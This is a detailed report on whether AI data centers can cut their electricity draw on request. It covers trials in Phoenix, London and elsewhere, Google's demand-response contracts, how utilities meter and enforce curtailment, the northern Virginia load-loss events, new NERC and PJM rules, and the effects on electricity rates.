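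In one test, the partners simulated a 2019 lightning strike after which Britain lost 1.38 GW of generation within seconds. The cluster cut its power by 30% in about 40 seconds. In another surprise test, it cut its power by 40% in roughly a minute. Published times vary somewhat, and Emerald AI's presentation gives "under 40 seconds and 80 seconds" for two such events.

Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius compare this speed to "industrial battery storage", which overstates it, since grid batteries can respond in a fraction of a second. But 40 seconds should be fast enough to protect an overloaded power line, so the 300 MW site could run at full power until one of its lines failed. It would be too slow to help in the first seconds after a fault, when ride-through matters.

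Other events lasted two to ten hours, with cuts of 10% to 40%. The ten-hour event required a cut of only 10%, and the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of normal speed. Another test imitated the surge in British electricity demand when viewers put their kettles on during a football match. The cluster cut its power by 35% for half an hour around halftime and by 25% for an hour at the end of the match.

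The partners reported that the cluster met all of more than 200 power targets. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* describes these as more than 200 events, but most of the targets were steps within the 22 events, so they are weaker evidence of reliability than 200 separate events would be. If the chance of failure is the same in each event, 22 successes don't rule out a failure rate as high as 13% at the 95% confidence level, and the 33 Phoenix experiments don't rule out a rate of 9%. The true rate could be far lower, but these trials are too short to show it.

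The work in London was also fairly easy to interrupt, because nobody was waiting for an immediate answer. The trial report lists only fine-tuning jobs, and *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) also mentions batch inference. The trial report notes that British grid companies may curtail a non-firm customer by up to 100%, far more than any cut the cluster made.

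### The other demonstrations

Sivaram counts six demonstrations, five of them on small clusters. Emerald AI ran all six with partners that included NVIDIA, one of its investors.

| Place | Partners named | GPUs | What was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Oracle, NVIDIA, Salt River Project, EPRI | 256 | A 25% cut for three hours |
| Chicago | NVIDIA | 80 | Control of jobs that the software could not identify |
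| London | National Grid, Nebius, NVIDIA, EPRI | 96 | Surprise signals and cuts of up to 40% |
| Virginia and Illinois | Oracle, NVIDIA, EPRI | 160 | Moving inference between regions |
| Hillsboro, Oregon | Portland General Electric, NVIDIA, EPRI | 144 | Cuts over several days, and one lasting 24 hours |

The test in Virginia and Illinois provides the most useful evidence on live requests, which Colangelo and colleagues did not adjust in Phoenix. Williams and colleagues used two identical Oracle clusters, in Ashburn and Chicago, each with 80 GPUs and drawing about 60 kilowatts. During a winter peak on Dominion's system, they lowered the Ashburn cluster's power limits over 15 minutes and kept them at the lower level for three hours. Software that distributes requests between the sites detected the slowdown in Ashburn and sent more requests to Chicago.

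About 10% of the traffic moved, and Chicago's power rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer on average for the first word of an answer, which few people would notice. But the traffic came from a benchmarking tool that imitated users, not from a real service. The 3.1 kilowatts is also only about 5% of one small cluster's power. Moving a large share of a busy service's traffic would require many idle GPUs at the receiving site, and companies short of GPUs have little reason to keep them idle.

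Chicago and Ashburn also belong to the same grid region, PJM. Moving computing work from Ashburn to Chicago can relieve an overloaded line in Virginia, but it would do little in a PJM-wide capacity shortage, because the same power plants serve both cities.

The Oregon test examined longer power cuts. According to a press release from Emerald AI, Portland General Electric sent commands based on the heat wave of June 2021, and the cluster cut its power by at least 25% for more than six hours on each of three consecutive days. In a simulation of freezing rain, it cut power by 20%. It also responded to a 24-hour emergency, but the release does not give the size of that cut. A backlog of delayed work should start to cause problems under these conditions, so the effect on lower-priority jobs would be the most informative result. The company says only that the system maximized performance within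 the power limits.

The sixth demonstration is probably the one in Santa Clara, California. In April, Silicon Valley Power (2026), the city's own utility, announced a pilot at a data center of several megawatts where NVIDIA runs AI work. The utility planned to send the signals itself, using Emerald AI's software. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that a California data center had "flexed its entire load" during a period of high demand. That could mean every server took part in a cut, or the site stopped drawing power from the grid altogether. Without knowing the size, depth and length of the cut, we can't tell from this result how well the method works on a whole site.

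Sivaram calls the six demonstrations "a strong track record of proof". They show steady progress from scheduled cuts to surprise signals and longer events. Utilities and EPRI sent many of the signals, which makes the results more credible than those of a company testing its own product. But Emerald AI has a large stake in the outcome, since investors valued it at $1.05 billion in August, about four times the figure reported in February. No independent group has yet repeated the trials with the software and published what happened to each job.

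### How much of the work is flexible

Outside researchers have begun studying how much of this flexibility a grid operator could count on. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) distinguishes workloads that are eligible for a cut from power reductions that the grid can depend on. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026) examines individual training jobs, since the same action may affect two jobs' power use very differently.

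A data center may be able to cut far less power than its flexible jobs use. For example, a 100 MW site might use 60 MW for training and batch jobs and 40 MW for live requests and supporting equipment. All 60 MW might be eligible for reduction, but if a third of those jobs have deadlines that day, 40 MW is left. If the operator can cut the remaining jobs by only half without breaking its promises to customers, it can dependably cut 20 MW. On another day, when customers use the site mostly for live requests, it might be able to cut only 10 MW. A conditional connection has to be based on what the site can cut on its worst day, and the operator needs batteries or generators to cover the rest of the required reduction.

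The mix of work may also be shifting toward tasks that are harder to pause. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* describes inference as a major cause of growth in data center demand and notes that companies are building sites specifically for it. If live requests make up most of the work at such a site, the operator can't pause much of it. Moving requests, using smaller models and keeping batch work for off-peak hours would all help, but none has a long record on a commercial service.

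The cuts achieved in trials are deep enough for some of the grid's needs but fall well short of others. The 300 MW site has to cut its full draw by a third, less than the 40% that the London cluster achieved. But the most constrained site in the PJM study needed a cut of almost two thirds, and slowing some jobs can't produce the near-total cuts that Johnson and colleagues found would be needed with 100 GW of new load.

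### Google's 1-gigawatt portfolio

Google's agreements with utilities are the largest example of a technology company promising this kind of flexibility. In March 2026, Google announced that it had included 1 GW of demand response in its long-term energy contracts (Terrell, 2026, *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*). It made its first agreements in 2025, with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, and has since signed others with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, which serves the Detroit area.

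Under these agreements, Google can limit or shift part of its machine learning work when a utility needs relief. Terrell does not distinguish between training and inference in this work. Google owns the data centers, writes the scheduling software and uses much of the computing itself, so it can choose to delay its own projects. A developer who rents a building to several tenants would need each tenant's consent.

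Google has contracted to make a gigawatt of demand reduction available, according to Terrell's announcement, and some of it relates to new data centers that the agreements are meant to connect sooner. Reuters reporter Kearney describes it as up to 1 GW available for curtailment at times of peak demand. Sivaram writes that Google "runs" a portfolio of roughly a gigawatt, which is a broader claim than the announcement supports. Google has probably not reduced its draw by that amount at one time, and with the contracts spread over several utilities, it may never need to.

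Terrell gives no figures for how often the utilities have called on Google, how deep or long the cuts were, or whether any fell short. He does acknowledge that each data center has limited flexibility and that the capability will be available only at certain locations. The contracts are valuable evidence that utilities will plan around a promise from a company of Google's size and wealth, but weaker evidence of how well the data centers perform when called on. Planners would learn more from a record of actual events at even one of these sites than from another test on a hundred GPUs.

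### From small clusters to whole sites

The five small trials used fewer than 750 GPUs in total. A site of several hundred megawatts would have tens of thousands or more, and would have to respond for years. Some parts of the method should scale easily, because sending a power limit to 10,000 GPUs is much like sending it to 100. Size also helps because the power changes from thousands of separate jobs starting and stopping partly cancel out, while on a small cluster a single job can change total power noticeably.

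But a large site may not have thousands of separate jobs, because companies sometimes train one model on most of a data center, with all the GPUs working in step. The software then has no low-priority jobs to cut back, so it has to slow or pause the whole run. If it slows only some GPUs, the rest have to wait for them. Training on this scale also causes rapid swings in power, because the chips use more when they calculate than when they exchange results. The site has to limit those swings while it follows the utility's signal.

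Cooling is another difference. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius acknowledge that a 100 MW site has to coordinate power, airflow and cooling across thousands of GPUs and many separate systems. Pumps and chillers respond more slowly than chips, so the draw at the utility's meter may fall later than the servers' draw, and by a smaller percentage.

Reducing a data center's draw on request is harder to sustain for years than in a five-day trial. SPP's conditional service can last seven years, during which a data center will probably replace many of its chips, update its software repeatedly and take on different customers. A site curtailed for 60 hours a year would have to reduce its draw for 420 hours over that period, including on days when its owner had an urgent deadline. Everyone involved in a trial wants the cut to succeed, but a commercial operator also has to weigh each cut against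 the value of the computing, so the contract's checks and penalties matter as much as the software.

Another risk is that if many data centers used the same control system, a faulty software update could leave dozens of them unable to cut their power at the same time, whereas a generator failure normally takes out one plant. Small trials at one site at a time don't measure this risk. Planners could reduce it by requiring each site to have a separate device that limits its draw if the software fails.

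### The Virginia site

The first public test at close to commercial scale is planned for the 96 MW Aurora AI Factory in Manassas, Virginia. NVIDIA, Emerald AI, the data center owner Digital Realty, PJM and EPRI announced the project on October 29, 2025. The building, at roughly 815,000 square feet, will hold about 25,000 GPUs, almost a hundred times as many as the Phoenix cluster. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) described the project as the first commercial rollout of software that adjusts a data center's draw in real time. NVIDIA now calls the site its Vera Rubin AI Factory Research Center, after the generation of chips it will use.

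The opening date has slipped. At the announcement, the partners planned to open the site in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2025). In March, Fortune (2026) reported that it would open later in the year "once a series of pilots prove successful". By June, Emerald AI was giving the opening date as the second half of 2026, and in September Sivaram still expected to turn the site on before the end of the year. As of early December, there were no press reports that it had opened.

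The site could answer several of the open questions, because its operators will have to control cooling and the rest of the building as well as the GPUs. Dominion, PJM and EPRI are helping to run the tests. But the site is NVIDIA's own research center, so it may be freer to delay work than a data center full of paying tenants. The most useful results would be readings from the utility's meter over a full summer and winter, the number of failed attempts to reduce power use, and the delay to each class of job.

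## How a promise of flexibility is measured and enforced

A grid operator that buys demand response from a hundred factories can tolerate some failures. If each factory promises 1 MW and fails independently in one event out of ten, the operator gets about 90 MW nearly every time, and it can sign up a few more factories to cover the gap. If a single data center promises 100 MW and fails just as often, the operator gets nothing in one event out of ten. When the operator needs the data center to cut its demand to protect a local line, a cut at a factory fifty miles away can't replace it.

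Suppose one of the two lines serving the 300 MW site fails while other customers are drawing their peak of 300 MW, and the site keeps drawing 300 MW despite an order to drop to 200 MW. The surviving line is then 100 MW over its limit. If the overload continues, the line heats up and sags until protective equipment switches it off, and the whole area loses power, including customers connected before the data center. Before connecting the site, the utility therefore needs good evidence that it will cut its load when ordered, and some way to force the cut if it doesn't.

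### Tests before the site draws full power

The utility can make the site prove that it can cut its power draw during commissioning, the tests between construction and normal operation. A useful test starts with the site running real work at full draw. The utility sends the signal without warning, and the draw measured at the substation has to fall to 200 MW within the agreed time and stay there for the longest event the contract allows. The testers can then break the communication link to confirm that the site drops to its firm level by itself. They can also repeat the test with the scheduling software switched off to confirm that a separate limiter works.

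A new data center may take years to fill with equipment, though. If it draws only 80 MW when it opens, it is already under its 200 MW limit and can't demonstrate a cut. One solution is to raise the limit in steps. The site could start at 200 MW, move to 250 MW after showing it can drop from 250 to 200, and reach 300 MW after another test.

Test results also go out of date as the owner replaces chips and takes on new tenants. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards for the power grid, has drafted a rule to address a similar problem, outdated data in planners' computer models. Data center owners would have to update their modeling data at least every 13 months and after any change the regional planner defines as significant, according to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation from the Texas grid operator.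 A utility could require a new curtailment test on the same schedule.

### Metering the site while it runs

The meter has to be where the site joins the grid, since GPU readings like those from the Phoenix trial leave out cooling and other equipment. An operator who relies on a fast cut in power also needs readings every few seconds, from a meter that the utility controls. Many large customers' billing meters record only average power over 15 minutes. If the line's limit is 200 MW, a site that draws 300 MW for five minutes and 150 MW for the next ten puts the line 100 MW over its limit for the first five minutes. The site's average is still 200 MW, so the billing record would show that it complied.

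### A baseline or a ceiling

Programs that pay customers to use less power usually measure the reduction against a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used. The estimate is often the customer's average use during the same hours on recent working days. A contract with a baseline might require a site to use 50 MW less than expected, while a contract with a ceiling might require it to stay under 200 MW.

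Suppose the 300 MW site spends a week on a large training run, drawing an average of 270 MW each afternoon. The run ends on Sunday night, so on Monday the site would draw 220 MW whatever the utility did. That afternoon one of the lines fails and the utility orders a 50 MW cut, but the owner does nothing in response.

| Monday afternoon | Power |
|---|---|
| Baseline from the previous week | 270 MW |
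| Actual draw | 220 MW |
| Reduction on paper | 50 MW |
| Real reduction | 0 MW |
| Amount above a 200 MW ceiling | 20 MW |

The site has complied in full when measured against the baseline, but the surviving line is carrying 520 MW, 20 MW above its safe limit. Under a ceiling, the operator would see the violation on the meter at once, without estimating anything.

Nobody cheated in this example, but an owner who expects a heat wave could raise the baseline by moving deferrable work into the afternoons used to set it. In 2013 the Rumford Paper Company in Maine agreed to pay a $10 million penalty after FERC's investigators concluded that it had inflated its baseline. The mill normally generated much of its own power, but it turned down its generator while New England's grid operator was setting the baseline. This made its usual draw from the grid look much larger than it was, and the mill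 then collected payments for "reductions" when it went back to normal. A data center with on-site generators could do the same thing.

Ceilings also have a long history. In California's interruptible program, which has the 180-hour limit, each customer names a ceiling, called its firm service level, and pays a penalty for energy it uses above that level during an event.

A ceiling works less well when the utility is paying for a reduction. A site that was going to draw 180 MW anyway stays under a 200 MW ceiling without doing anything. This doesn't harm the line, but if the utility pays the site for it, other customers get nothing for their money. So a ceiling suits a conditional connection, where the site's reward is access to the grid, and a baseline is more useful for extra reductions that the site sells. A site that does both needs a rule against counting the same megawatts twice. If the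 utility has already ordered it down to 200 MW and it has sold a further 50 MW cut, it should have to reach 150 MW.

### When the site does not respond

A penalty has to cost the owner more than they gain by ignoring the order. Suppose the site's computing earns $1,500 for every MWh it uses. Keeping the conditional 100 MW running through a four-hour event would use 400 MWh and earn $600,000. A penalty of $1,000 per MWh would take back $400,000, leaving the owner $200,000 ahead. At $5,000 per MWh, the penalty would be $2 million and the owner would have a good reason to comply. But even a large fine comes after the event, so it can't relieve a line while it is overheating, and it can't make a site respond if its control software has failed.

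Losing conditional service would cost the owner far more. If the utility held the site to 200 MW for 30 days, the owner would lose the use of up to 72,000 MWh, worth $108 million at the same rate. The utility can also scale the sanction to the shortfall. A site that only gets down to 230 MW has still proved that it can cut 70 MW, so the utility could limit it to 270 MW until it passes a new test. Suspension is harder to use against a site with no firm service, because it would shut the site down. A utility might hesitate to do that to a customer that had spent billions of dollars on the building and its chips.

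If the site is still above its ceiling when the deadline passes, the operator's last resort is to disconnect it remotely by opening a circuit breaker at the substation. This protects the line whether or not the data center cooperates, but the wiring needs to let the operator cut only the flexible load. If three separate 100 MW circuits feed the site, the operator can open one and leave the firm 200 MW running. If a single breaker controls everything, the operator has to drop all 300 MW, including the 200 MW the customer was entitled to keep. Separating the circuits after construction would be expensive, so the parties need to agree on the wiring before the site is built.

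It is less clear which regulator can impose these terms. FERC rejected most of PJM's large-load plan in October, partly because, it said, the plan's curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The state commission may therefore have to approve the ceiling and the penalties for a data center that buys its power at retail.

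### Data centers that leave without being asked

Utilities also have to prevent the opposite failure, in which many data centers drop off the grid at once without an order. Power plants can't cut their output instantly, so they briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because the lines are carrying less power. Generators respond by reducing their output, but POWER Magazine points out that those already at their minimum can't reduce it further.

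The event of July 10, 2024 is the best documented case. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* places it only in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern half of the country, but PJM places it in Dominion's territory. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment correctly disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds. Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, so utilities program the lines to reconnect automatically. This line tried three times from each end, but the fault remained. The area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but during them the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

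Computers can't tolerate dips that deep, so a data center has an uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries that takes over as soon as the voltage falls and returns the computers to grid power when the voltage recovers. Most of the demand would have returned almost immediately if some sites hadn't also had a control that counted disturbances. NERC found that after three disturbances within a minute, this control typically switched the site to backup power, where it stayed until someone reconnected it by hand.

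When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. Other sites used a flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries, and those systems usually have to be switched back to the grid manually too. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centers, and no utility equipment had disconnected any of them.

The grid coped with the sudden loss of demand. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that was supporting it. NERC was concerned that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants but not for a loss of demand on this scale. Each data center had protected its own computers as its designers intended, so its owner had little reason to see a problem.

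Dominion's zone had another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. In the 2026 event, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centers drawing 2,970 MW began moving to backup power. Their departure raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to leave the grid as well. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than Dominion's total of about 3,800 MW.) Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, or nearly 4%. Operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC allows. But the second wave is worrying because it means that one group of data centers leaving the grid can cause another to leave.

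A ride-through rule sets how far voltage or frequency may stray, and for how long, before a site may disconnect. To prevent a repeat of 2024, it must also cover several dips in quick succession and how soon a site that has switched to its batteries must return to grid power. In many cases the owner may only have to change settings, but an owner whose system has to be switched back manually might have to replace equipment.

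Ride-through matters especially for a flexible data center because a line failure is also a reason to curtail it. When one of the two lines fails, the 300 MW site has to stay connected through the voltage dip, return to its previous draw, and then reduce it smoothly to 200 MW over the following minutes. If the site switches everything to its generators in the first second, it protects the remaining line but adds to the surge in voltage and frequency. The same contract needs to cover both ride-through and curtailment, and engineers need to test them together. It also needs to limit how quickly the site returns to full power, since NERC warns that demand coming back too quickly can be as hard to manage as a power plant that ramps too fast.

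### What NERC and PJM filed in November 2026

NERC's standards are mandatory for the utilities, power producers and grid operators registered with it, but until now data centers have not had to register. So when NERC issued an alert about computing loads in May 2026, it could only give orders to companies that deal with data centers. Those companies had until August 3 to report on their progress, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Utilities with no data centers yet also had to act if they could receive a request from one (NERC, 2026). A NERC working group had already concluded that registered companies "cannot adequately address" several of the serious risks, according to Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*.

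FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of July 16, gave NERC until December 31 to file its first standards for computing loads and asked for registration rules by the same date. The commission wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The largest disconnection in PJM's history happened six days after the order. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

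| | NERC's standards | PJM's tariff change |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 MW, connected at 100 kilovolts or more | Computing loads of at least 50 MW in PJM's region |
| Main duties | Supply data and models, cooperate with studies, obey operating instructions, record disturbances | Stay connected through defined voltage and frequency disturbances |
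| When | After FERC's approval, which one utility expects in early 2027 | Proposed start on January 16, 2027, with a year or more for existing sites |

NERC's first draft, in April, would have covered sites as small as 20 MW. By the final ballot in October, the threshold was 50 MW at 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by a manager at the Houston utility CenterPoint, compares thresholds using NERC's data. US data center load would reach 79.5 GW by the end of 2027, and the 50 MW threshold would cover about 86% of it, compared with about 80% for a 75 MW threshold.

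In August, NERC published drafts of three standards. The first covers connection and modeling. Utilities would have to write requirements specifically for computing sites and study each new site, including how it behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. The owner would have to supply details such as the settings that make the site disconnect and how it is likely to use its computers. The second covers daily operation and would require data centers to give grid operators the data they need and follow their instructions. The third would require recorders on the main transformer or where the site joins the grid, so that engineers can reconstruct what happened during a fault.

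These standards could strengthen curtailment contracts, even though NERC did not write them for that purpose. A data center that ignored an operator's order to reduce its draw might break a federal standard as well as its contract, and federal penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The recorders would help less with everyday compliance. The transformer's owner would be responsible for them, and that may be the data center, so the utility would still want its own meter.

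NERC's first standards do not set minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. Meier reports that a NERC working group has recommended national voltage requirements adapted from those of the Texas grid operator, and separate frequency requirements for each of the country's main grids.

PJM's filing of November 16 would fill this gap sooner in its own region. PJM (2026) says a new site would have to demonstrate ride-through as a condition of connecting and operating. Existing sites would have a year to comply, counted from the effective date or the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM already serves about 10 GW of these loads, and much of that could keep its present settings until January 2028, so another event like July's remains possible until then. PJM believes the new rules would have reduced the effects of that event if data centers had followed them.

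FERC's June order, quoted in PJM (2026), raised the concern that PJM's tariff did not specify "ramp rate or ride-through requirements". The November filing addresses ride-through and leaves ramp rates for later. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, describes a separate filing in which PJM proposes to study new power plants and large loads together in a single one-year review.

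### How far this meets the alliance's request

The AI Energy Management Alliance wants data centers to know their duties before they connect, and wants technical requirements to be the same from place to place. The grid operators largely agree that ride-through requirements should be set before data centers connect. David Souder, who runs system operations at PJM, said in August that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system". Under PJM's proposal, a developer would know the rule before buying power supplies and could choose ones that meet it. Owners of existing sites designed their protection before the rule existed, so they would not have that advantage.

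Standardization is less advanced. Most of the new proposals start at 50 MW, but the Texas grid operator's rules start at 75 MW and treat factories and data centers alike. The grid operator MISO has proposed to call a load "computational" if it exceeds 50 MW and includes at least 25 MW of information technology (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). A 100 MW factory with 25 MW of servers would meet that definition but probably not NERC's, which applies to sites that mainly house computing equipment. NERC deliberately left technical details out of its first standards because they are still changing and may need to differ between regions. Each regional planner would decide, for example, which changes to a site require a new study.

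Neither proposal would standardize the flexibility itself, so curtailment terms would still vary by utility or grid operator. NERC must submit a plan for its next round of standards to FERC by March 1, 2027. The topics its working group has planned so far are ride-through, event reporting, better models, and studies of what happens when many data centers disconnect together. They do not include a common test for promised curtailment.

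## Who pays and who gains

Developers have a strong reason to accept curtailment if it gets them connected sooner. A 100 MW data center that opens three years early can use up to 2.63 million MWh in that time (100 × 8,760 × 3). If it cuts half its load for 100 hours a year over 15 years, it gives up 75,000 MWh (50 × 100 × 15). The gain is about 35 times the loss, not counting the cost of any equipment.

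### What an earlier connection is worth

Longer curtailment alone would rarely cancel out the energy gained by connecting sooner. The site would have to run at half load for about 3,500 hours a year, or 40% of the time, before it lost as much energy as it gained. If curtailment ended after three years, when the utility finished its upgrades, the site would lose only 15,000 MWh, and the ratio of energy gained to energy lost would rise to 175 to 1.

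But the ratio compares energy, and a developer cares about profit. A developer who waits three years also buys the chips three years later, and the site may then run just as long. Suppose again that computing earns $1,500 per MWh. By connecting early, the developer earns up to $3.9 billion in revenue during those three years and loses about $113 million to curtailment. If only a tenth of the early revenue is profit that the developer would not have made later, the gain is about $390 million, or three and a half times the loss.

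Equipment costs can use up much of the gain. To keep every computer running through a four-hour cut of 50 MW, the site needs 200 MWh of batteries, which cost $60 million at an assumed $300,000 per MWh. A 16-hour cut needs 800 MWh, which costs $240 million, more than half the gain.

Customer contracts may be the tightest limit on curtailment. A tenant who has bought 99.9% availability will accept fewer than nine hours of interruption a year. The developer must then keep that tenant's machines running with batteries or generators, or find tenants who will accept slower service at a discount. James Kacergis of TeraWulf, which is building a 750 MW data center, told Construction Dive that nobody yet knows how much curtailment customers will accept.

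Ordinary payments for demand response are a weaker incentive. A credit of $100,000 a year per megawatt would pay the site $5 million for its 50 MW, less than the $7.5 million in revenue it would lose from 100 hours of curtailment. Isaac Barrow, who manages data center accounts at Portland General Electric, told Construction Dive that traditional bill credits are too small to guarantee that AI data centers will cut back. Steven Carlini of Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, said that developers "would take 80%" of a data center over nothing.

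This incentive weakens once the site has firm service, because the developer already has its early connection and only the small credit remains. Other customers can count on 15 years of flexibility only if the contract requires it.

### How a new customer changes other people's rates

Much of a utility's cost, such as the debt on its lines and power plants, hardly changes with the amount of electricity it sells. A new customer who helps to pay that cost can lower everyone's rates. But if the utility has to build expensive equipment for the new customer, rates can rise. Ignoring details of how regulators set rates, the average changes by

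(cost of serving the new load + cost of making room for it − revenue from it) ÷ total sales

*The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026), a study from the consultancy Brattle, gives a simple example. A utility sells 13 million MWh a year at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. New customers buy another 5 million MWh and pay $450 million. If the utility serves them entirely by building new infrastructure, it spends $500 million a year, and the $50 million shortfall raises the average rate by 0.3 cents. With flexible demand, it spends $350 million on serving them and $30 million on making room for them, and the $70 million surplus lowers the average rate by 0.4 cents.

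The same data center can therefore raise rates in one place and lower them in another. EPRI adds that rate design and cost allocation also determine whether existing customers benefit. Hledik and colleagues point to some historical support for lower rates: in 24 states, demand grew between 2019 and 2024 while rates fell after inflation. But that correlation may not hold now that utilities are building for much faster growth. Hledik and colleagues assume that new capacity costs 30% more than a utility's existing capacity does on average.

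Lower costs also have to reach customers' bills. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of combining new, higher costs with old, lower sales when they ask regulators for a rate increase. If the regulator accepts this, the utility charges a rate based on the old sales, sells more electricity than that, and keeps the extra revenue at least until the next rate case.

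Regions with a capacity market have a further problem, because an auction sets one price for new and existing power plants. Suppose a region buys 100 GW of capacity at $50,000 per MW, or $5 billion a year. Data centers then add 5 GW of demand, and the price doubles. The region now pays $10.5 billion a year. The data centers pay $500 million of that, and everyone else pays $10 billion, up from $5 billion, for the same 100 GW.

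PJM's auction for the year starting in June 2027 cost $16.4 billion. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of that, including $6.2 billion for data centers not yet built, Utility Dive reported. Over three auctions, forecasts of additional data center demand accounted for $21.3 billion, or 45% of the total.

Data centers account for a much smaller share of total wholesale costs, which include energy and transmission. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that these costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion so far in 2026, and that the monitor attributed 9% of them to data center load. That share is still large for other customers if it comes on top of costs they would have paid anyway.

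Flexible data centers can relieve the capacity market only to the extent that their flexibility reduces how much capacity PJM buys. If all 5 GW in the example can be curtailed and PJM buys no capacity for it, the capacity price need not change. If the data centers can cut only a fifth of their load, PJM still has to buy capacity for the other 4 GW.

### The Brattle estimate

Sivaram cites a Brattle study for the claim that each 10% increase in grid use lowers rates by about 3.4%. The study does include that figure, but it applies to one hypothetical utility and doesn't support a general rule.

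The utility has a peak of 3,000 MW, and new customers add 1,000 MW, half from large loads such as data centers and half from smaller ones such as electric cars. Without efforts to use the grid better, rates rise by 1.4%. With them, average use climbs from 43% to 53% of generating capacity, and rates fall by 3.4%. The "10%" is ten percentage points, or an increase of almost a quarter. The study does not show that a second gain of the same size would lower rates by another 3.4%, and Hledik and colleagues warn of diminishing returns.

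Data centers also provide only part of the improvement. The utility can serve 250 MW of the large loads without new infrastructure because those loads cut their use at peak demand or supply their own power. It also pays for 500 MW of smaller resources, including home batteries, controlled car charging and energy efficiency. After a discount for reliability, these count as 450 MW of generation, so they account for nearly two thirds of the generating capacity the utility avoids building. For transmission, they count as only 125 MW, and the large loads contribute more. None of the study's seven alternative scenarios covers a utility with flexible data centers alone.

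The result depends on the cost of those smaller resources, which Hledik and colleagues set at $50 per kilowatt a year, assuming that customers or technology companies pay for part of the equipment. Doubling that cost shrinks the savings, but rates still fall. Slides from Brattle, apparently from another version of the analysis, show rates falling by 1.4% to 12% in the cases with better use of the grid. In the 12% case, the utility meets all the new demand without building anything.

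Google helped pay for the study. Brattle lists Google as a member of the Utilize Coalition, which commissioned the work with the nonprofit GridLab. The coalition also includes Verrus, another member of the alliance, and several companies that sell home energy equipment. Coalition members reviewed a draft. The sponsorship is a smaller concern than how the alliance has used the number, because the assumptions are public and Brattle describes the study as a proof of concept.

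The study also shows why a utility might prefer to build. Its imaginary utility earns $317 million a year without growth, $435 million if it builds for all the new demand, and $390 million if it uses the grid better. Customers save in the last case, but shareholders earn $45 million less than they would from building. Hledik and colleagues reduce this shortfall by giving shareholders a tenth of the net savings from the smaller resources, an arrangement that most regulators would have to approve as a new policy.

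Hledik and colleagues modeled a utility that owns its power plants and charges customers the plants' average cost. But they acknowledge that where utilities buy capacity in a market, prices may stay high if demand grows much faster than supply, and they cite PJM as an example.

### The Duke estimate

A second estimate comes from Duke University, whose earlier study of headroom is the source of the alliance's 100 GW figure. Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing modeled the next decade of power plant construction with and without flexible data centers. In most of their scenarios, according to the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), flexibility saves the electricity system $40 billion to $150 billion. Retail prices are 0.5% to 2.8% lower, and data centers pay $2.50 to $8 less per MWh. Utilities invest 10% to 50% less in new gas plants of the most efficient type.

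Press accounts have linked the retail savings to a 1% to 2% cut in peak demand, but they differ on whose peak is cut. Construction Dive describes it as data centers' own peak, while Nexithon Technologies' *The fastest way to connect a data centre* (2026) describes it as the whole system's. If data centers make up a tenth of the system's peak, the second cut is ten times as large as the first. The institute's summary gives neither figure. It mentions 1% only for the low end of the gas-plant range, where flexibility "only avoids 1% of peak hours", which is a share of hours, not of megawatts. The summary therefore doesn't support quoting the price range as the result of a 1% to 2% cut in the peak.

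The Nicholas Institute and Brattle figures use different baselines. The Nicholas Institute compares flexible data centers with data centers that do little to adjust their demand, so households could pay 2.8% less than in that case and still pay more than they do today. Brattle's main figure compares rates with those of a utility that has no growth.

| Estimate | Compared with | Change in average rates |
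|---|---|---|
| Hledik and colleagues, growth without better use of the grid | No growth | +1.4% |
| Hledik and colleagues, growth with better use | No growth | −3.4% |
| Hledik and colleagues, growth with better use | Growth without better use | −4.8% |
| Nicholas Institute, flexible data centers | Data centers with little flexibility | −0.5% to −2.8% |

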